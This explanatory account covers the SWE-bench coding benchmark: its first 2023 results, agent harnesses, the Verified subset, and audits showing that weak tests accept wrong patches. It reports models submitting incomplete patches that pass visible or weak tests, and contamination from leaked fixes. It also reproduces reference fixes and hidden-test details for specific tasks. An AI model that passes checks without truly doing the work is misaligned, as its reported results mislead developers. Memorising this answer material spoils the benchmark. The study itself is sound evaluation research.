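The task astropy-14365 comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. It concerns QDP, a plain-text format for tables of measurements. A QDP file can contain a command such as `READ SERR 1 2`, which means that the first two quantities each come with an error bar. Astropy recognised the command only in capitals. The user who filed the issue pointed out that QDP itself ignores capitalisation and that people often write these files by hand, and asked for Astropy to stop expecting "all-caps" commands. The issue includes this file, which Astropy refused to read:

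```
read serr 1 2
1 0.5 1 0.5
```

In the 2023 experiments, Claude 2 received the issue and the file of Astropy code that needed editing. That code uses *regular expressions*, which are patterns that describe what a piece of text can look like. Claude 2 found the pattern for commands and put it in lower case. (In a patch, a minus sign marks a line to delete and a plus sign a line to add.)

```
- _command_re = r"READ [TS]ERR(\s+[0-9]+)+"
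+ _command_re = r"read [ts]err(\s+[0-9]+)+"
```

The new pattern matches the command in the issue but not the same command in capitals, so files that used to load would now fail. The patch failed the FAIL_TO_PASS test and broke existing tests.

The reference solution changes two lines in different parts of the same file. The first change adds the option `re.IGNORECASE`, which makes Astropy ignore capitalisation when it decides what kind of line it is reading. The second deals with `NO`, which marks a missing value in the table:

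```
- if v == "NO":
+ if v.upper() == "NO":
```

Al Fahim, Rafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bug Report Specification Refinement with Trajectory Guidance for Automated Program Repair* that the issue never mentions missing values. But with only the first change, Astropy would accept a data line containing `no` and then try to read `no` as a number.

The task's one FAIL_TO_PASS test loads a sample file in lower case, including missing values. Eight PASS_TO_PASS tests check that the rest of the QDP reader still works. Patches in later papers show which incomplete fixes these tests reject. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes a model that early in training made only the commands case-insensitive. It submitted the patch because all the tests it could see passed, but the patch failed the hidden test. After more training, the model also handled the missing values and passed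 all nine tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) presents a deliberately incomplete patch that passes the tests even though it accepts `NO` and `no` but not `No`.

| Patch | `read serr` | `READ SERR` | `no` | `No` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | not resolved |
| Commands only | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | not resolved |
| Incomplete patch from *SWE-ABS* | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | resolved |
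| Reference solution | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | resolved |

The verdict on the second patch is debatable. The patch fixes the handling of commands, which is all that the issue's title, example and request cover. But according to the issue, QDP is not case sensitive, and a careful programmer who opened the file would find the other comparison that expects capitals. The user would probably have wanted both changes, but would also have been glad of the first. The third patch is wrong by the same standard but gets a better grade because no test includes `No`.

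### What happened when the models had to search

No model in 2023 could take in a whole project at once. Jimenez and colleagues therefore selected some of the files and put them in a prompt with the issue and an example of a patch. The model had one attempt to write a patch, and it could not open other files or run any code.

They selected the files in two ways. The first was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, in this case the issue, and gives rare words more weight. The second, called the "oracle" setting, supplied exactly the files that the reference solution edits. An engineer starting on an issue doesn't have that information, but comparing the two settings shows how much of the difficulty came from finding the right files. The table gives Claude 2's results.

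| Code in the prompt | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| BM25, up to 13,000 tokens | 1.96% |
| BM25, up to 27,000 tokens | 1.87% |
| BM25, up to 50,000 tokens | 1.22% |
| The files that the reference solution edits | 4.80% |
| The same files, cut down to the lines around each edit | 5.93% |

With a limit of 27,000 tokens, BM25 retrieved all the necessary files for about 40% of tasks and none of them for almost half. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased the average share of necessary files retrieved from 30% to 51%, but Claude 2 resolved fewer tasks. The harm from the additional irrelevant code evidently outweighed the benefit of the additional relevant code.

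Providing the right files more than doubled the score. In the last row, Claude 2 saw only the lines that the reference solution changes and 15 lines on either side, which nearly reveals where the fault is, but it still failed on 94% of tasks. Difficulty finding the relevant code therefore explains only part of the low scores, although this last test also removed surrounding code that a model might have needed.

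Some failures came from the difficulty of writing a valid patch more than from misunderstanding the problem. A patch has to give line numbers and reproduce the neighbouring lines accurately, and models had seen few patches in training. With BM25 retrieval, the harness could apply Claude 2's patches for only 43% of tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues had Claude 2 rewrite whole files instead, it resolved 2.2% of tasks in the oracle setting, compared with 4.8% when it wrote patches.

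The other models did no better. With BM25, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of tasks and ChatGPT 0.17%. (The published table also includes Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, at 3.79%.) The researchers also trained two models, called SWE-Llama, on issues and fixes from 37 other projects. The larger one resolved 3.97% of tasks when given the right files, but only 0.70% with BM25. Every file in its training prompts had needed a change, so it had learned to edit whatever files it received.

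At these levels, small differences in rank mean little. Claude 2 led GPT-4 Turbo by about 15 tasks out of 2,294. Models with similar scores also solved different tasks. In the oracle setting, Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks and the larger SWE-Llama resolved 91, but Claude 2 resolved only 42% of those that SWE-Llama did. All of these models could read only text, which put some issues beyond them. Images appear in 32% of the issues from the charting library Matplotlib.

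The fixes had been public on GitHub before the models' release, so contamination was possible. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before 2023 with newer ones and found little difference in performance for most models. Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. This is weak evidence that leaked answers didn't matter, because only 244 tasks dated from 2023 and Claude 2 resolved about ten of them.

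Testing a system on all 2,294 tasks was slow and expensive, so the team released SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks whose reference solutions each edit a single file. Lite also excludes issues with images, outside links or very short descriptions, and it is easier than the full benchmark.

### Patches that broke something else

HumanEval gives a model no existing program to damage. On SWE-bench, damage was common. Jimenez and colleagues report test outcomes for 1,078 of Claude 2's patches in the oracle setting:

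| | All PASS_TO_PASS tests pass | Some PASS_TO_PASS tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| All FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass | 110 (resolved) | 26 |
| Some FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass | 15 | 20 |
| No FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass | 471 | 436 |

Nearly half of the patches (482) made at least one working test fail. Most of these hadn't fixed the issue either, so they would have scored zero anyway. The PASS_TO_PASS tests changed the result for the 26 patches in the top right. Without those tests, Claude 2 would have had 136 successes instead of 110.

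About 60% of tasks have only one FAIL_TO_PASS test, so a partial result is impossible on them. The small numbers in the middle row therefore don't mean that models either understood a problem completely or missed it.

In a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, one section of a page was formatted incorrectly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the reference solution checks the setting first. As a result, a test with the setting off failed. The issue had described only the case with the setting on, and SWE-Llama treated that case as the whole requirement, much as Claude 2 did with the lowercase command in Astropy.

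Models also changed less code than people did. Claude 2's usable patches added 4.2 lines and removed 1.9 on average, while the reference solutions for the same tasks added 12.0 and removed 5.8. A short patch can still be good. In a Django task about hiding a button, SWE-Llama passed the tests with a smaller edit than the reference solution, and Jimenez and colleagues thought it was arguably cleaner. They also found that human fixes were often longer because they improved the surrounding code and prevented related problems, which wasn't needed to resolve the issue.

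### What an issue leaves to the system

A HumanEval prompt or a ClassEval skeleton describes the code to be written, but an issue usually describes only what a user saw. The system has to find the cause, decide what the software should do instead, and make the change without breaking anything that other people rely on. In *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, a survey of 133 studies, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat understanding the issue and locating the faulty code as separate stages before editing, and note that the issue may not reveal the root cause.

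The 2023 experiments isolated the search step by supplying the right files, but they could not separate working out what the user wants from writing the code. Later work by Al Fahim and colleagues gives some idea of how much working out what the user wants matters. They ran an agent through each repository once, discarded any patch it wrote, and used the record of its exploration to write a fuller bug report explaining the cause, the required behaviour and the parts of the code involved. They then checked these statements against the repository and removed the unsupported ones. Neither the agent nor the rewriting step had access to the reference solution or the test results. According to the rewritten report for the Astropy task, missing values should work in any capitalisation.

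A fresh agent then attempted the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using the same tools with the original and rewritten issues. With GPT-5-mini, it resolved 41.0% from the original issues and 59.7% from the rewritten ones. With MiniMax M2.5, it resolved 54.7% and 64.3%. The rewritten issues spelled out information that the originals had left implicit. All of it came from the repository, so in principle the agent could have worked it out the first time. Clearer wording can't explain the whole gain, because the system with the rewritten report had in effect explored each project twice. Without the checking step, GPT-5-mini's score fell to 48.0%, so the report's accuracy mattered too.

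### Tests written for one fix

SWE-bench relies on the tests a contributor wrote for one fix to determine whether any other fix is correct. The contributor usually knew what the fix looked like when adding the tests, and wanted to make sure the bug didn't come back. The contributor had no reason to allow for a different solution or to catch mistakes that this fix didn't make. The maintainers could also read the code before merging it, so they never had to rely on the tests alone.

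The assumption often holds. In a Matplotlib task, a user wanted a chart function to accept 0 and 1 in place of `False` and `True`. Claude 2 added a check for those two numbers, whereas the reference solution accepts anything that isn't text. The two solutions treat the number 2 differently, but the issue doesn't mention 2, and both pass the tests.

Test-based grading works less well when a test checks a detail that only the original fix would have. OpenAI later found that one scikit-learn task requires a warning with the exact wording that contributors had agreed on in the pull request, which a system given only the issue could hardly produce. In 2023 nobody had measured how often this happened, but later audits found that it was common.

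Jimenez and colleagues warned that passing tests is not enough to show that generated code is reliable, since models often wrote code that was less thorough, less efficient or harder to read than a person's. In another scikit-learn task, a function crashed when its input consisted of true and false values. Claude 2 wrote a new conversion function and passed the tests. The reference solution does the same conversion by adding an option to an existing function call, which a reviewer would probably have preferred.

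## SWE-bench Verified and the rise in scores, 2024 to 2026

In October 2023 the best score on SWE-bench was 1.96%. In July 2026 Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 on a 500-task subset called SWE-bench Verified. Better models account for most of that rise, but much of the early progress came from better harnesses and from dropping tasks that software developers judged unfair.

### Commands for reading and editing

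*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, May 2024) let a model work through a project one command at a time. With this harness, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of the full benchmark, up from 1.31% when it was given files from a keyword search and one attempt to write a patch.

A model can already search and edit files through an ordinary Linux terminal, but Yang and colleagues found that models used it badly. Searches returned pages of irrelevant matches, and editing several lines at once took awkward commands that gave no sign of whether they had worked. SWE-agent adds simpler ones:

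| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `find_file`, `search_file`, `search_dir` | Look for a file name, or for text in a file or folder. If there are more than 50 matches, the harness shows none and suggests a narrower search |
| `open`, `goto`, `scroll_up`, `scroll_down` | Show 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers |
| `edit` | Replaces a range of lines and shows the result. If the new code contains a serious error such as bad syntax, the harness discards the edit and shows the error |

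On the Astropy issue from the previous section, an agent could search for `SERR`, open the matching file, and write a short script that tries to load the user's lower-case table. After editing the pattern, it could rerun the script and then run the project's existing tests. Those tests would have exposed Claude 2's mistake, but not the need to handle a lower-case `no`, because nobody had written that requirement down.

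To find out which commands mattered, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the harness at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The full version resolved 18.0%. The score fell to 10.3% without the `edit` command, 15.0% without the check for errors, and 12.7% when the harness showed whole files instead of 100 lines. With a search tool that showed matches one by one, as many code editors do, the agent scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no special search commands. It often stepped through every match until it ran out of budget or context window. A difference of three percentage points is only nine tasks, so the larger effects are more reliable.

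An agent with only the ordinary terminal resolved 11.0%, which was still four times the score with keyword search (2.67%). Most of the benefit therefore came from letting the model act and see results, and the special commands added another seven points. (The paper's introduction gives this last gain as 10.7 points, which matches a comparison with a terminal agent that had not seen a worked example.)

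In just over half of the runs on the full benchmark, the agent still made at least one edit that the harness rejected, and each failure made the next edit more likely to fail. Successful runs typically took about 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. Yang and colleagues concluded that a bigger budget would probably not have helped much.

### A fixed sequence instead of an agent

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether the model needed to choose its own steps. An agent might take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, and an early mistake could mislead it for the rest of the run. Their program instead takes the model through the same three stages for every issue.

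The first stage locates the fault. The model receives the issue and a list of the project's folders and files, and picks the files most likely to need changes. A separate search adds files whose code is close in meaning to the issue. The model then reads an outline of the top three files, containing little more than the names of their classes and functions, and chooses the parts to read in full. It then selects the places to edit from those parts.

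To repair the fault, the model writes 40 candidate patches, each quoting the lines to replace and giving the new ones. This format doesn't need exact line numbers, a requirement that had made many of Claude 2's patches unusable.

The last stage validates the patches and picks one. The model writes tests that should reproduce the reported bug, and the program discards any that don't show the bug on the unrepaired code. It then runs the project's existing tests on all 40 patches and keeps the patches that break the fewest tests. Among these, it prefers patches that pass the new test, and submits whichever patch occurs most often.

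With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks (32.0%) at an average cost of $0.70. No other open-source system did better at the time, although a commercial one reached 43.0%. OpenAI adopted Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and its o1 models.

The weakest step was writing tests from the issue. For 213 of the 300 tasks, the model produced a test that showed the bug on the original code. When Xia and colleagues applied the reference solutions, which the maintainers had accepted, only 94 of these tests reported that the issue was fixed. Some of the others were bad tests, but Xia and colleagues also point out that an issue may not contain enough information to write a complete test. If no patch passes the new test, the program ignores it.

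### One model, several scores

Several teams had built harnesses for GPT-4o by late 2024, so their SWE-bench Lite results give an idea of how much the harness mattered. Xia and colleagues collected these scores from the public leaderboard and each team's reports.

| Harness, all with GPT-4o | Resolved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 18.3% | $2.53 |
| Moatless | 24.7% | $0.14 |
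| AutoCodeRover-v2 | 30.7% | not reported |
| Agentless | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| MentatBot (commercial) | 38.0% | not reported |

The best harness resolved twice as many tasks as the worst with the same model. The gap was wider in an older comparison reported by OpenAI, where GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval system to 28.3% with an agent system called CodeR.

A harness can also change which model scores highest. Claude 3 Opus had done better than GPT-4 Turbo with keyword search, but with SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.47% and Claude 3 Opus 10.46%. Yang and colleagues had developed SWE-agent's commands using GPT-4 Turbo, which may have given it an advantage. They also tried Llama 3, but it could read too little text at once to work as an agent, so the gains from a harness depend on whether the model can use it.

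The effect of the harness was smaller for later models but still large enough to reorder a leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15%. (The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives both figures in percentage points.) In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, its computing environment and its limits on text, then retested important models. The same models scored significantly higher.

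In Epoch AI's current set-up, the model can run terminal commands and has two tools for editing files, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Epoch AI chose these tools because other developers often adopt them and their public specifications have changed little. After each turn, the harness shows the model how much of its text allowance is left. An awkward editing tool or a tight limit could lower a model's score for reasons that have little to do with how well the model understands the issue.

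The harness can also add to the specification in the issue. For example, Epoch AI's prompt includes an instruction not to modify the project's tests. Without it, a model might rename a method and update the tests to match, which can be good programming, but the hidden tests would still use the old name and fail. The instruction therefore gives the model a hint about how the grader works.

To prevent cheating, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the project history from after the issue, which contains the human fix. Evaluators have also left out different sets of tasks that wouldn't run reliably on their computers. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI calculates that its omissions could change a score by at most 3.2 points and expects the real effect to be far smaller.

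### The 2024 review

By the summer of 2024, researchers had found that some SWE-bench tasks were unfair. Xia and colleagues read all of SWE-bench Lite and found that 4.3% of the issues contained the exact reference patch, 10.0% lacked information needed for a solution, and 5.0% proposed a misleading solution. OpenAI, which wanted to use SWE-bench to track its models' ability to work autonomously, had also found tasks that looked nearly impossible. It worked with the benchmark's creators on a larger review, which produced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

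OpenAI hired 93 developers with experience in Python and gave each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks to three of them. They answered two main questions:

- Is the issue so vague that it would be unfair to test a system on it?
- Do the FAIL_TO_PASS tests reject valid solutions?

The annotators answered on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed. They also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other serious problem. One good task concerns a SymPy function that crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue gives that expression, and the hidden test checks that the function now handles it, so any real fix will pass.

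The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of tasks in total, so at least 31% had both problems. Some overlap is expected, because a requirement that appears in the test but not in the issue can count as either problem.

These percentages are higher than a typical reviewer would give, because OpenAI used the most severe of the three reviewers' answers. If reviewers flagged tests independently, each would need to flag only 27% of tasks for the combined figure to reach 61%. The reviewers had time to study each project but weren't necessarily experts in it, so they may have found some issues vague that a maintainer would have understood. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, but it preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones.

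About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI selected 500 of them. It kept as many as possible of those that would take over an hour and chose the rest at random. Only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer that long, and 196 would take less than 15 minutes. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team also introduced the container-based evaluation harness, because faulty installations had made some valid patches fail.

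GPT-4o with Agentless resolved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified. Verified has fewer long tasks, which could have explained the gain, so OpenAI also compared scores within each band of difficulty. Scores rose there too, most clearly for the shorter tasks, where there was the most data. Removing unfair tasks therefore raised scores independently of the change in difficulty.

The two scores also give a rough estimate of how often GPT-4o resolved the discarded tasks. If it resolved 33.2% of the 31.7% that were kept, those tasks contributed about 10.5 points of its 16% on the whole benchmark. The other 5.5 points must have come from the discarded 68.3%, so it resolved about 8% of them, which suggests that they were much harder to pass but that many were still possible.

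### From 33% to 96%

The table lists scores from the first experiments to mid-2026. The first two rows give scores on the full benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Date | System | Tasks | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 with keyword search | Full SWE-bench | 1.96% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent | Full SWE-bench | 12.47% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | Verified | 33.2% |
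| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 63.7% |
| August 2025 | Best published score | Verified | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified | 93.9% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Verified | 96.0% |

The tasks stayed the same from August 2024, so changes in the benchmark can't explain the 63-point rise that followed. Harnesses also improved, but if switching harnesses changes a recent model's score by at most 11 to 15 points, better models must account for most of the rise. Some of the newer models' advantage may have come from seeing the answers in training, which the audits in the next section investigated.

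Progress seemed to stall in late 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. At that level, details of the method could affect the score as much as a new model did. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 81.42%, half a point above Opus 4.5, with a prompt that Anthropic had modified. The usual figure for Opus 4.6 is 80.8%, slightly below Opus 4.5. OpenAI suspected that flaws in the tasks explained many of the remaining failures and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

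Two months later Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so the plateau near 80% had not been a ceiling. A commenter in the online discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* called this a "huge discontinuous jump" and had not been sure that such a score was possible. OpenAI could still be right about the tasks, because a model can pass an unfair test by guessing or remembering the unstated requirement.

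The highest score a developer has published on its own pages is 96.0%, an average over five runs, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Vals AI tested 88 models with a harness that leaves most of the work to the model, and its results agree. It also breaks the results down by the reviewers' estimates of how long each fix would take.

| Model | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) |
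|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 97% | 95% | 100% |

Across all groups, each model scores about 96 or 97%. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo needed special commands to edit files reliably, whereas these models do well with standard terminal tools. For two of the three models, the longest fixes are no harder than the short ones. The few tasks the models still fail probably have some other flaw, such as a test that requires an unstated detail.

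A model released now can improve on these scores by only a few points. Ofir Press, one of the benchmark's creators, wrote on Hacker News that Verified was saturated at 93.9%, though models that had not reached that level still had room to improve. Vals AI has archived its Verified leaderboard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, omits Verified and reports scores on three other versions of SWE-bench, including SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI recommended in February.

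### Other languages, images, new issues and paid work

SWE-bench Verified covers 12 Python projects. *SWE-bench Multilingual* has 300 tasks in nine other programming languages. *Multi-SWE-bench*, which ByteDance released in 2025, has 1,632 tasks in seven languages, including Java, Rust and C++. Scores in other languages used to be much lower than in Python, but the gap has narrowed. Claude Opus 5 resolved 89.5% of SWE-bench Multilingual and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 89.1%.

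Issues that include images remain harder for models to resolve. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) uses JavaScript projects whose issues include screenshots or design mock-ups as part of the specification. For example, a user may write only that a chart "looks wrong" and attach an image of it. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 38.4% of these tasks, Claude Opus 5 59.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 54.7%. Anthropic ran Opus 5 on its own version of the test harness, so its figures may not be comparable with those of other laboratories. Scores could be low because models have trouble understanding the images or turning them into code, or because the tests accept only one particular appearance.

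Verified is also a fixed set of old issues, all of them public before today's models were trained. Two other benchmarks keep adding new issues. Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live* (2025) began with 1,319 tasks from issues filed since 2024 and automates the slow work of installing each project. *SWE-rebench* uses only issues from the last few weeks or months. Its February 2026 round used issues filed between 2 January and 1 March in 46 repositories, according to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*.

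Claude Opus 4.6 came first in that round with 65.3%, about 15 points below its score on Verified. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* lists GPT-5.2 second with 64.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2 sixth with 60.9%. AI Productivity argues that new tasks reveal differences between models that contamination had hidden, since the top six on Verified were only 1.3 points apart. The evidence for this is thin. The round had 57 tasks, so each task is worth 1.75 points and first place led sixth by only two or three tasks. The overall drop from Verified is too large to be chance, but it could be due to harder issues, a different harness or the lack of leaked answers. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare old and new issues of similar difficulty in the same harness.

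Volunteers wrote most of the fixes in SWE-bench, and the fixes had no set price. *SWE-Lancer* (2025), from OpenAI, uses more than 1,400 jobs that a software company had posted on the freelance site Upwork, with total pay of $1 million. The jobs range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature, and a model can be scored by how much money it would have earned. In some tasks the model acts as the manager and chooses between freelancers' proposals, and the grader compares its choice with the real manager's.

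SWE-Lancer also tests solutions to its coding tasks differently. Professional engineers wrote tests that operate the finished application as a user would, by clicking buttons and filling in forms. These tests don't depend on function names inside the program, so they allow a wider range of solutions than a contributor's unit tests do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original experiments, solved 26.2% of the coding tasks in the public part of the benchmark.

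## Audits of SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

The tests in SWE-bench Verified can accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones. In OpenAI's 2024 review, developers checked whether the tests rejected correct patches, but not whether they accepted incorrect ones. Later auditors looked for both errors, and for signs that models had already been exposed to the solutions.

### Wrong patches that passed

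SWE-Bench+ (2024), an early audit, covered one agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, on the full SWE-bench. It compared the agent's passing patches with the human fixes and judged 31% of them suspicious because the tests were too weak to show whether they worked. For another 33%, it found that the issue or its comments gave away the solution, but this figure overstates the leak because the standard prompt leaves out the comments.

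Reading patches by hand is slow, so later teams relied more on tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran each project's full test suite, including many tests that the SWE-bench harness doesn't run, on the 877 patches with which three agents had passed Verified tasks. After excluding failures that concerned only coding style, they found that 68 patches (7.8%) broke something that the reference solution left working. The agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

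One of these patches changed how Django saves session data in an older format. It passed the tests from the pull request but failed a test in another file for the function that reads that format, apparently because the function couldn't read what the patched code had saved.

Existing tests catch only the mistakes that somebody anticipated, so Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which looks for cases where an agent's patch and the reference solution behave differently. It finds the functions that lead to the changed code, gives both patches to a small language model, and prompts it to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to discard tests whose results vary by chance.

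PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the algebra library. A user had created the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off, and SymPy had raised an error about "imaginary coordinates" although both numbers were real. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This fixed the user's example, but it also made SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates, which it should reject. The reference solution fixes the check instead.

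A Matplotlib task shows why so many cases were undecidable. Saving a chart to a file failed because the chart contained a link to its canvas, the object that draws it on the screen. The agent's patch dropped the canvas before saving and left it empty after loading, a common way to handle this problem. The reference solution kept the canvas available after loading. The researchers found nothing in the issue or the repository to show whether anybody needs it then.

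All of these tasks had passed the 2024 review, so an issue can evidently describe a problem clearly and still not specify much of what a patch should do. A grader that counted every departure from the reference solution as an error would require patches to match one programmer's choices.

Counting only the certain errors, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong and that these patches had raised the agents' scores by about 6 points. The agents more often changed too much than too little. In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from a change found only in the agent's patch, and in 4 it came from a change found only in the reference solution.

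### New tests and new rankings

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for tasks that at least one agent had passed. When an agent's patch and the reference solution gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers reviewed the case.

One task from the charting library Seaborn was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test used only data with missing values in both x and y. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a new one with a missing value only in x.

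The researchers found 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks with inadequate tests. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for those tasks, and 92 of them failed the new tests.

The harness also had a fault in how it read the text log to determine which tests passed. When an entry took up two lines, it could record a comment as the name of a test, as it did with "Regression for #9362" in one Django task. Such errors affected the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks. Correcting them exposed 79 wrong patches, which brought the total to 169 after allowing for overlap.

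The corrections lowered most of the leading agents' scores by only about a point, but 11 of 45 agents changed rank. Amazon's agent had led another agent, devlo, by 0.8 points, and after the corrections both had 53.6%.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) used GPT-5 to write new tests from the issue, the reference solution and the existing tests, then to loosen any that required an incidental detail, such as the exact wording of an error message. It next added tests for lines of code related to the fix that no test had run. Finally, GPT-5 wrote faulty versions of the reference solution that could pass the tests, along with new tests to catch them. Three models voted on whether each version was wrong. If a correct version failed a test, GPT-5 loosened that test.

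The team applied these tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), and the average score fell by 14.6 points. The leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. All 30 agents changed rank, although the top five were originally only 2.4 points apart.

Most of the improvement came from the initial tests, which caught at least one bad patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests to cover the unexecuted lines raised the number of tasks to only 198, while using the faulty versions raised it to 251. Code coverage had been a similarly weak guide for HumanEval+.

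The team inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 had unfair new tests, which required details of the reference solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the main results. They also recalculated the results without the 53 tasks, which lowered the rejected share to 15.2%.

Even the corrected tests depend on judgments about behavior the issue doesn't specify. For example, one Django issue asks for a change in how Django starts the PostgreSQL database program and passes it the password. The reference solution first converts the password to text, the only type the operating system accepts here. Twenty-five patches didn't, so they would fail if the password in the settings were a number. Converting it is good practice, but the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and many users would never notice the difference.

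| Study | Patches checked | Method | Judged wrong | Fall in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from 3 agents | All of the project's own tests | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Comparison with the reference, then inspection of a sample | about 11% | about 6 points |
| Yu and colleagues | Passing patches from 45 agents | Tests by GPT-4o and a corrected log reader | 169 patches | about 1 point |
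| *SWE-ABS*, without the 53 tasks | 11,041 from 30 agents | Tests by GPT-5 designed to catch faulty fixes | 15.2% | 11.2 points |
| *SWE-ABS* | The same 11,041 | The same, with the unfair tests corrected | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

The 7.8% figure is the most reliable because it relies on tests that the projects' developers wrote for their own use. The higher figures probably include many real errors that those tests missed. In a sample of 100 patches that the new tests rejected, *SWE-ABS* classified 46 as faulty logic and 29 as incomplete fixes. But the higher figures also depend more on assuming that the reference solution defines correct behaviour, and Wang and colleagues often found no basis for that assumption.

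### Correct patches that failed

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

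| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Underspecified prompt | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| All flawed tasks | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

(OpenAI called the first two "narrow" and "wide" tests at the time.)

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 kept failing them, and unfair tests are one cause of such failures. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of Verified. The 362 tasks outside the audit may also have flaws, but o3 passed them reliably, so their tests can be satisfied.

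Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, were invalid. It noted that the true figure could be near 5% if one assumes programmers know each project's conventions. The estimates therefore differ partly because the reviewers made different assumptions about what a reader could reasonably infer.

The task pylint-4551 has an overly strict test. It involves pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes and comes with Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Python programmers can state a value's type in the code, as in `a: str = None`, which says that `a` should be text. A user complained that pyreverse ignored these type hints and asked to see "something like" `a : String` in the diagram.

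The pull request added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests begin by importing it:

```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. If a system solves the problem with a function called `read_type_hint`, or without a new function, this line raises an `ImportError` before any test in the file runs, and the patch fails even if the diagrams are perfect. Jimenez and colleagues used a filter against such tasks in 2023, but it missed this one.

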